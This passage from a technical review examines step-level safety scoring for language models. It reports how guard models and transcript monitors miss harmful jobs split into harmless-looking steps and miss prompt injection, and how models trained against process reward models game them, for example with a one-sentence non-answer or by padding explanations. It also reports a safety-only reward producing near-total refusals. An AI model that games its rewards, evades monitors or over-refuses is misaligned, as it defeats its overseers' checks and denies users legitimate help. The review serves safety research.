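Steps can also be harmless individually but harmful together. Suppose steps A and B are harmful in combination, but A is harmless when C follows it and B is harmless when it follows D. A scorer that receives only one step at a time must give A the same score whether B or C follows. To flag the harmful pair, it has to flag A or B, so it also flags at least one of the harmless traces. More training data can't fix this, because the scorer's input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

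*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for the equivalent problem in conversations, where every exchange stays below the threshold but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that three guard models classified about 97% of the isolated subtasks of harmful jobs as benign, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. Those verdicts were correct given only the isolated subtasks, so guard models need more context rather than stricter criteria.

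A PRM already has part of that view, since it reads the request and all the earlier steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) gives an idea of how much this helps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, including jobs that a user had split into innocuous requests. At a threshold that flagged at most 10% of benign runs, a monitor that rated the agent's current action from the latest message alone caught 78% of the harmful split jobs. When it could also read everything before that message, it caught 94%, and its AUROC rose from 90% to 95%.

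The monitor without history did surprisingly well, perhaps because the agent usually explains its action in the same message and so repeats some of the context. Reasoning traces may also repeat context in a way that helps a monitor. Gemma 4 wrote all the transcripts and also served as the monitor here, so it may do worse when monitoring other agents.

History can mislead a monitor that rates the wrong thing. Another version of the monitor read the same full transcript but judged the intent behind all the messages together. It did slightly better on split jobs, with an AUROC of 96%, but on prompt injection, where a malicious instruction arrives in a tool's output, it scored 52%, about the same as guessing. The harmful and harmless runs both contained a malicious instruction and differed only in whether the agent obeyed it. The monitor that rated the agent's action reached 98.5% on these runs.

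If someone spreads a harmful task over several conversations or accounts, each trace may be harmless from beginning to end, and a PRM can't use history it doesn't have. Anthropic suggests that thinking about everyone who might send a message can help in such cases, and it should help with pieces that few people need for ordinary purposes. But when almost everyone who asks for a piece has a legitimate reason, the same exercise would lead a model to help, so only a system that links the conversations could detect the task.

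### Combining step scores

A developer who has a score for every step often wants one number for the trace. Four simple rules are the maximum, the mean, the last score, and the product rule, which is one minus the product of the safe probabilities:

1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ).

The table applies them to three traces. The scores in the last row are the forecasts for the medicines trace.

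| Step scores | Maximum | Mean | Last | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at each of eight steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.9, then 0.01 at seven steps | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.06, 0.13, 0.75, 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

Only the product rule raises a trace's overall score when eight steps are each slightly suspicious. But eight scores of 0.1 could come from a harmful job done in small pieces or from a long harmless trace on a sensitive subject, and the product rule gives both 0.57. No rule can distinguish the two traces if their step scores are the same, so a developer who needs to separate them has to improve the scorer.

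The correct rule depends on what the scores measure. The product rule is exact if each score is the probability that harm begins at that step, given that it hasn't begun already. Zhang, Shan and colleagues use the same calculation in their mathematical model of irreversible errors. If the scores are forecasts, the last one is the right choice, because it already accounts for every earlier step. For the medicines trace, that gives 0.19, whereas the product rule counts the danger at step 3 again after step 4 has removed most of it. The maximum is suitable when each score rates only the content of its own step and one dangerous passage is enough to make the whole response harmful. In training, the choice of rule also affects what the model learns to write.

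The mean can work well as a summary, but it is a poor basis for an alarm because harmless steps dilute a harmful one, as in the second row. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a language model scored each exchange in isolation, and the average closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. According to the paper, isolated scores can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. A close match across many conversations could easily hide a few where that happened.

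Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average can't detect persistence. If every message scores s, the average is s for any weights and any number of messages, so twenty suspicious messages look no worse than one. Corll's alternative is designed for filters that match word patterns and can't call a language model. It starts from the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that score above zero, plus bonuses, for instance when the messages match several types of pattern. If four messages each score 0.5 and match the same type of pattern, their average is 0.5, but this method gives them 0.95, which is above the blocking threshold of 0.7.

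However, the formula rewards density rather than length. A conversation with a single message scored 0.5 also gets 0.95, so the formula doesn't fully solve the problem that the proof identifies. It would also need a minimum score for counting a step before it could work with a PRM. PRM scores are rarely exactly zero, so without that minimum, nearly every trace would get the full 0.45.

In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 91% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of benign conversations. Corll had built most of the attacks from the types of sentences the patterns were meant to match. On two other collections, where the attacks used ordinary language, the formula caught none, because the messages scored zero and all of these rules give zero when every message score is zero.

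### Onset as an interval

Harm that builds up over many steps may not start at a single step. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal, normally with the first tool call after it commits to that goal. An alarm counts as timely only if the monitor's first flag falls inside the window.

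In their main example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It commits to passing on the stolen information at message 67 and does so at message 68. The window for flagging runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 is too late to prevent anything.

An interval is a better target than a point for harm of this kind, and it makes small disagreements about the exact step matter less. Some disagreement remains because someone still has to decide where the interval starts. Drafting the email at message 14, for example, was arguably already a harmful commitment. For the split jobs, a language model chose the starting point. In a check on 40 transcripts, labels from different models agreed exactly in 67.5%.

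The monitors were much worse at timing their flags than at detecting harmful runs. On split jobs, the monitor that rated the agent's actions with full history caught 94% of harmful runs, but at its best threshold for timing, its first flag fell inside the window in only 43%. The best monitor reached 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, Gemma's timing scores were about 12 points lower on average.

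Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The researchers read 21 of them and found that most were on preparatory steps, while one came after a prefix with no harmful content. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points. As with onset labels, a flag before the window counts as an error even if it accurately predicted harm.

The benchmark also includes copies of harmful runs in which the agent refuses partway through. In the hardest version, the refusal comes exactly where the agent would otherwise have made its first harmful commitment. With most of the models tested, monitors told to rate the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, far more than the 10% they were allowed on ordinary benign runs. The monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation typically gave the refusal a suspicion score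 of 8 or 9 out of 10. That score may well be right as a judgement of the user, but it is wrong for the agent's latest step, and a guard that acted on it would interrupt the agent for refusing.

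## What happens when models are optimised against step scores

Most of the error rates so far were measured on texts that nobody had written or selected to get a good score. Once a developer uses a score to choose responses or train a model, a response can succeed either by being safe or by being unsafe in a way the score misses. The second is called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A person who keeps trying until a guard lets a harmful response through is also searching for its mistakes, and a low error rate on ordinary text doesn't measure how long that search will take.

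### Choosing the highest-scoring response

Suppose that one response in 100 is harmful, passes a safety filter and gets a higher reward than any safe response. If an application samples N responses and returns the accepted one with the highest reward, the probability that it returns a harmful one is at least

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴺ,

which is 1% for one sample, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The filter is no less accurate at 500 samples than at one. But its mistakes are more likely to be among the candidates, and the reward model picks one whenever it can.

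Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a general version of this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. When N is large, the safety of the returned response depends on whether harmful or safe responses dominate the very highest rewards among those the filter accepts. If harmful ones do, the probability of returning one approaches 1 as N grows, however rare the filter's mistakes are. Drawing more samples can make the result safer if safe responses dominate instead.

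In their experiment, choosing from more samples raised the share of harmful responses with one reward model and lowered it with another. They sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to decide which accepted responses were harmful. With a single sample, 9.1% of the returned responses were harmful. With all 256, the share rose to 13.4% when the Beaver reward model selected the response, but fell to 6.8% with Skywork-Reward-V2. Both reward models selected from the same filtered responses. Harmful responses returned because the filter had left no safe alternative made up only 1.6% of the total, so nearly all the difference came from how often each reward model ranked a harmful response above a safe one.

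The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is modest, and it includes mistakes by the classifier used as the standard. But it shows that a filter's error rate on single responses can understate the harm in the responses an application returns. The constant 7% in the earlier resampling example therefore holds only if there is no further selection among the accepted responses.

The proofs cover only complete responses sampled independently, so they don't apply to beam search. Wachi and colleagues suggest that stepwise search may amplify a filter's errors more, but they didn't test this.

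### Three tests of mathematical PRMs

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three mathematical PRMs under increasing pressure, first with edited solutions, then with inputs found by a search, and finally with reinforcement learning. The PRMs were Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM.

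Skywork's PRMs forecast the probability of success after each step, and the last step's score is used as the solution's score. Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step, so its output is closer to a content score, and the solution gets the lowest of its step scores.

In the first test, a language model edited ProcessBench solutions or the questions they answered. The table shows how much the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed on average.

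| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| A false assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes of style, but they detected corrupted reasoning unevenly. Skywork's average score hardly fell when a solution gained a false assumption. Qwen's fell a lot, but this average combines solutions that lost nearly all their score with many that lost almost none. The paper is inconsistent about solutions paired with unrelated questions. According to its text, Skywork usually penalises them and Qwen mostly doesn't, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen. The safest reading is that both PRMs often miss the mismatch.

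In the second test, the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then tried the strings on eight flawed solutions that the search hadn't used. The smaller Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's rose from 0.32 to 0.39 at most, and the Qwen PRM's never rose by more than about 0.02.

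This resistance is encouraging, but eight solutions are a tiny sample. Even on the solutions used for the search, the added tokens lowered Qwen's score from 0.66 to 0.44. The PRM may be robust, or this search may just have worked badly on it.

The third test supports the more pessimistic interpretation. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME problems with a common method called GRPO, using only a PRM's score as the reward. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and response i gets the advantage

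Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The model being trained was probably too weak to solve many AIME problems with any reward, so the low accuracy alone doesn't show that the PRM's scores were misleading. The large rise in reward with little change in accuracy is the evidence for reward hacking.

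To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions had an average score of 0.246. The trained model's had 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169/0.395 = 43%.

The other 57% survived rewording, so it came from the content of the solutions. But accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero, so most of it probably came from content that the PRM scored highly for something other than better reasoning.

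In the first test, rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02, about an eighth of the drop here. The two figures come from PRMs of different sizes and from different problems, but they illustrate how a score can be almost insensitive to style on ordinary solutions and quite sensitive to it on solutions from a model trained against that score.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that looks for errors has nothing to penalise. This PRM had resisted the search, but in training the model exploited it with ordinary text.

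### Which errors a model exploits

Better accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a better training reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers that check a model's final answer to a maths problem against the known answer. On answers that a rule-based check had rejected, fine-tuning a small verifier raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But a model trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached an average accuracy of 55.6% at best, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the original verifier. Some fine-tuned verifiers in the study were also easier to hack than the off-the-shelf models they outperformed on the fixed test.

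Finding out which errors do the damage requires knowing the true reward for every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate this reward exactly. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model must explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out which features determined each decision. The true reward is the F1 score of the model's named features against the program's. It scores finished explanations rather than each step as the model writes it, but it does assess the reasoning as well as the decision.

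The researchers then replaced the exact score with faulty versions and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. Selection error is the probability that the faulty score prefers the worse of two explanations. The true score was 0.73 before this training. Where the table gives two results, they come from two training runs.

| Training reward | Selection error | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
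| Exact score | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| 5% random errors per feature | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 15% random errors per feature | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| 30% random errors per feature | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the features settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Under the two rewards that didn't penalise irrelevant features, the model learned to name more features than it needed, because naming nearly all of them is always enough to settle the decision. It ended up naming seven or eight, compared with about four under the exact score. In one of these runs, the faulty score on new cases reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. Under the reward that checked only the decision, nearly every response got full marks. As a result, in 137 of 150 training steps, the responses in each group had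 equal rewards, so all their advantages were zero and the model learned nothing.

The damage from random errors looks inconsistent with the mathematics study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, where flipping 40% of the rewards lowered performance by only four points. The difference may come from how finely the reward is divided. With a 15% error rate on each of ten features, about 80% of explanations contain at least one error (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Step labels have the same weakness, since a trace with many steps is more likely to contain at least one labelling error.

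Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their runs with a formula for the loss in true score compared with exact training:

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that taught the model anything. They estimate β as 1.81 for rewards that overrate explanations and 0.77 for rewards that underrate them. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted damage is 0.22 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

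These coefficients aren't safe to reuse. In ten further runs with different software and models, the reward that checked only whether the features settled the decision always did some damage, but only 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. Overrating was still more damaging per unit of s × u, but the difference in β doesn't mean that it did more damage overall, because the runs with overrating had more steps that taught nothing. In the table, random errors and padding lowered the true score by similar amounts at similar selection errors.

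The sign of the error still helps predict what the model will do. Random errors mostly wasted training, while overrating taught the model a specific habit that persisted. On real access policies that it hadn't seen, the padding model still named almost every feature. Its F1 was the highest of the models tested because those policies happen to reward indiscriminate answers, so an evaluator who looked only at F1 would have chosen the hacked model.

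Errors in the overall level of the scores mattered much less. A reward based on out-of-date rules scored explanations about 0.3 too low on average, yet training with it gave true scores of 0.88 and 0.84, close to those from the exact reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so an error that is the same for every response has no effect, as in best-of-N.

### Guard models as rewards

Something like the collapse into an empty sentence can also happen with safety rewards. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with Qwen3Guard as the only source of reward. A response earned 1 if the guard judged both the trace and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" counted as unsafe. To avoid measuring success with the same guard, the team used two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, to judge safety afterwards. These are the results with thinking switched on:

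| Reward | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Guard only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Mixed | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The guard made no obvious mistake here, because a refusal is safe and the reward measured only safety. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones, so a high refusal rate isn't wrong in itself. But even if the 95.2% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 104 of the harmless requests.

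The mixed reward added a helpfulness score from another reward model, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. A refusal therefore scored higher than a harmful response but lower than most safe and useful ones. This returned refusals to their original level and kept most of the safety gain, although the stricter of the two judges still rated about one response in six unsafe. The two judges had differed by 15 points before training, so their 14-point difference afterwards isn't evidence that the model had learned to exploit one of them.

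A reward for safety alone overrates refusals, in the access-rule study's terms, because the developer also wants the model to be useful. This qualifies the study's recommendation to prefer a reward that underrates responses if some bias is unavoidable. If harm scores produced more false alarms, fewer harmful responses would be rewarded, but the model would also learn to avoid sensitive subjects, and the safety leaflet in the medicines example would be among the first things it stopped writing.

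### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Two methods from 2026 try to reward safe reasoning more directly. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward for a harmful request into four parts: whether the trace identifies the risks, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer offers a useful alternative. GPT-4o grades each part, and the reward is the sum of the four grades.

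Splitting the reward into four parts made the model's reasoning traces much safer. On the *Beyond Safe Answers* benchmark, training a 7-billion-parameter model with a single safety reward raised its rate of safe answers from 72% to 99%, but raised its score for safe reasoning only from 25% to 27%. With the four-part reward, the model's answers were equally safe and its reasoning score was 78%.

The check for harmful content contributed most to safe responses. Removing it lowered the share of safe responses to a set of adversarial requests from 98% to 66%, while removing the reward for identifying risks lowered the share to 90%.

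The reward for identifying risks resembles the one that led the access-rule model to pad. The grader checks whether the trace covers every key risk on a prepared list, but its instructions don't penalise a trace for adding risks that aren't there. Training on harmless requests partly counters this, because the trace must then conclude that the request is safe. Including these requests cut the model's wrongful refusals of harmless test prompts from an average of 48% to 22%, still well above the untrained model's 5%. It also lowered the model's average safety from 99% to 96%.

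SARA, the method in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, comes closer to a step score. A judge model reads each sentence of the trace and looks for the first one that both recognises a harmful request and uses this as a reason not to help. If k sentences come before it in a trace of n sentences, the awareness score is 1 − k/n. The full reward for a harmful request is

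½ × trace safety × awareness + ½ × answer safety.

A model could raise its awareness score, and so its reward, by writing more after the sentence that contains the recognition. If two sentences come before that one, the score is 0.80 in a ten-sentence trace but 0.96 in a fifty-sentence trace. Anyone who uses this formula should therefore monitor the length of traces.

The results below compare the parts of the reward to show how much recognition helps the answers. The model has 8 billion parameters and was tested on ordinary harmful requests.

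| Reward for harmful requests | Traces that recognise the harm | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.6% | 79.8% |
| Awareness only | 71.4% | 87.4% |
| Answer safety only | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| Full reward | 72.8% | 95.4% |

Rewarding only the answers led the model to recognise harm in its traces nearly as often as rewarding recognition itself did, and made its answers much safer. Penalising a trace can likewise clean up its wording without changing the model's behaviour. The full reward was more useful against an attack that forces the trace to begin with harmful text. With it, the model recognised the harm in 75% of traces, compared with 58% when the reward covered only answers, though slightly fewer answers were safe (97% compared with 99%). Under another attack, which targets the reasoning process, 48% of answers were still unsafe after training with the full reward.

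### Checking whether the gains are real

The judge that rewarded SARA's recognition sentences also measured recognition after training, so the improvement might have come only from phrases that this judge scored highly. To check, the researchers had two other models judge the same kind of output. Under the forced-opening attack, SARA's advantage over the answer-only reward was 17 points according to the original judge, and 15 and 18 points according to the others. One of the new judges comes from the same model family as the original and may share its mistakes, but the other comes from a different family. This is fairly strong evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to produce phrases that one judge scored highly.

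Three people also labelled 100 responses, and the original judge matched their majority label for recognition on 93 of them. These responses seem to come from a model before SARA training. If so, the agreement shows that the judge was accurate on ordinary text, but so were the PRMs that failed in *Reward Under Attack*.

For SAVeR², Sun and colleagues included outputs from the trained model in the sample that people labelled. The labellers found no unsafe responses, and Llama Guard, which measured safety in the main tests, agreed with them 99% of the time. This check is more convincing because Llama Guard had no part in the reward. GPT-4o's grades also agreed well with human grades on all four parts of the reward, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.87. But Sun and colleagues don't rule out a bias that people and the automated graders share, such as accepting cautious-sounding text too readily.

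### Defences and their measured effects

Some defences weaken the pressure on the score. Instead of always returning the accepted response with the highest reward, Wachi and colleagues' method picks one at random, with better odds for higher rewards and a limit on how uneven the odds can be. Let κ be the harmful share of the accepted responses, and let C measure the unevenness, with C = 1 for a purely random choice. The probability P of returning a harmful response then satisfies

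|P − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

With κ = 9% and C = 1.1, P can't exceed about 18%, however many responses the system samples. In the experiment with Beaver, the method kept the share of harmful responses closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork-Reward-V2, it returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for always taking the highest reward. The method limits the damage from a bad ranking but also gives up some of the benefit of a good one, and it can't remove harmful responses that the filter has accepted.

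Another defence is to test the reward before training a model on it. Arunkumar and colleagues do this by measuring selection error on prepared explanations whose true scores they know. In one case, they expected the trained model to exploit a language model judge, because the judge overrated explanations at the start of training. But the test showed that the judge ranked explanations well, and the trained model reached a true score of 0.87, the same as the average with the exact reward.

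Whether a verifier writes out its reasoning may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict were easy to fool with meaningless text, while those that output a verdict directly were much more robust. One of the direct verifiers showed no reward hacking when used in training. This favours the usual kind of PRM over a prompted judge, but the Skywork and Qwen PRMs also output scores directly and both failed, so it isn't a general rule.

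Better instructions reduce a grader's ordinary errors. Sun and colleagues had a second model write guidelines for each request, listing the risks and the safe advice that a good response might mention. The guidelines cut GPT-4o's average error against human grades from 0.16 to 0.10, but Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether they also made the reward harder to hack. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses and training them on corrupted solutions, but they tested neither idea.

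### Applying the mathematical results to harm

*Reward Under Attack* and Huang and colleagues' main experiments covered only mathematics, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* covered explanations of access decisions. The safety studies used real harm judgements, but none trained a model against a separate harm score for every step. The prediction that a model would exploit such a score therefore combines evidence of reward hacking in mathematics with evidence that models exploit safety rewards for whole responses. The prediction seems likely to be right, but we don't know how quickly the model would begin exploiting the score or what it would learn to write.

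A direct test would train a model on a step-level harm score and compare the score with an independent judgement at successive stages of training. There are no known answers, so people would have to make that judgement by labelling samples from each stage. If they find no harmful response in a random sample of n, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 responses per stage, all of them harmless. The labellers would also have to agree on what counts as harmful. They should rate usefulness as well, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test of harm alone.

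The rewording test needs more care. Rewording a trace that contains a dangerous method doesn't remove the method, so a large change in the harm score would suggest that the PRM is reacting to style. With a slur or a demeaning remark, the wording may itself be the harm, so a changed score could be correct.
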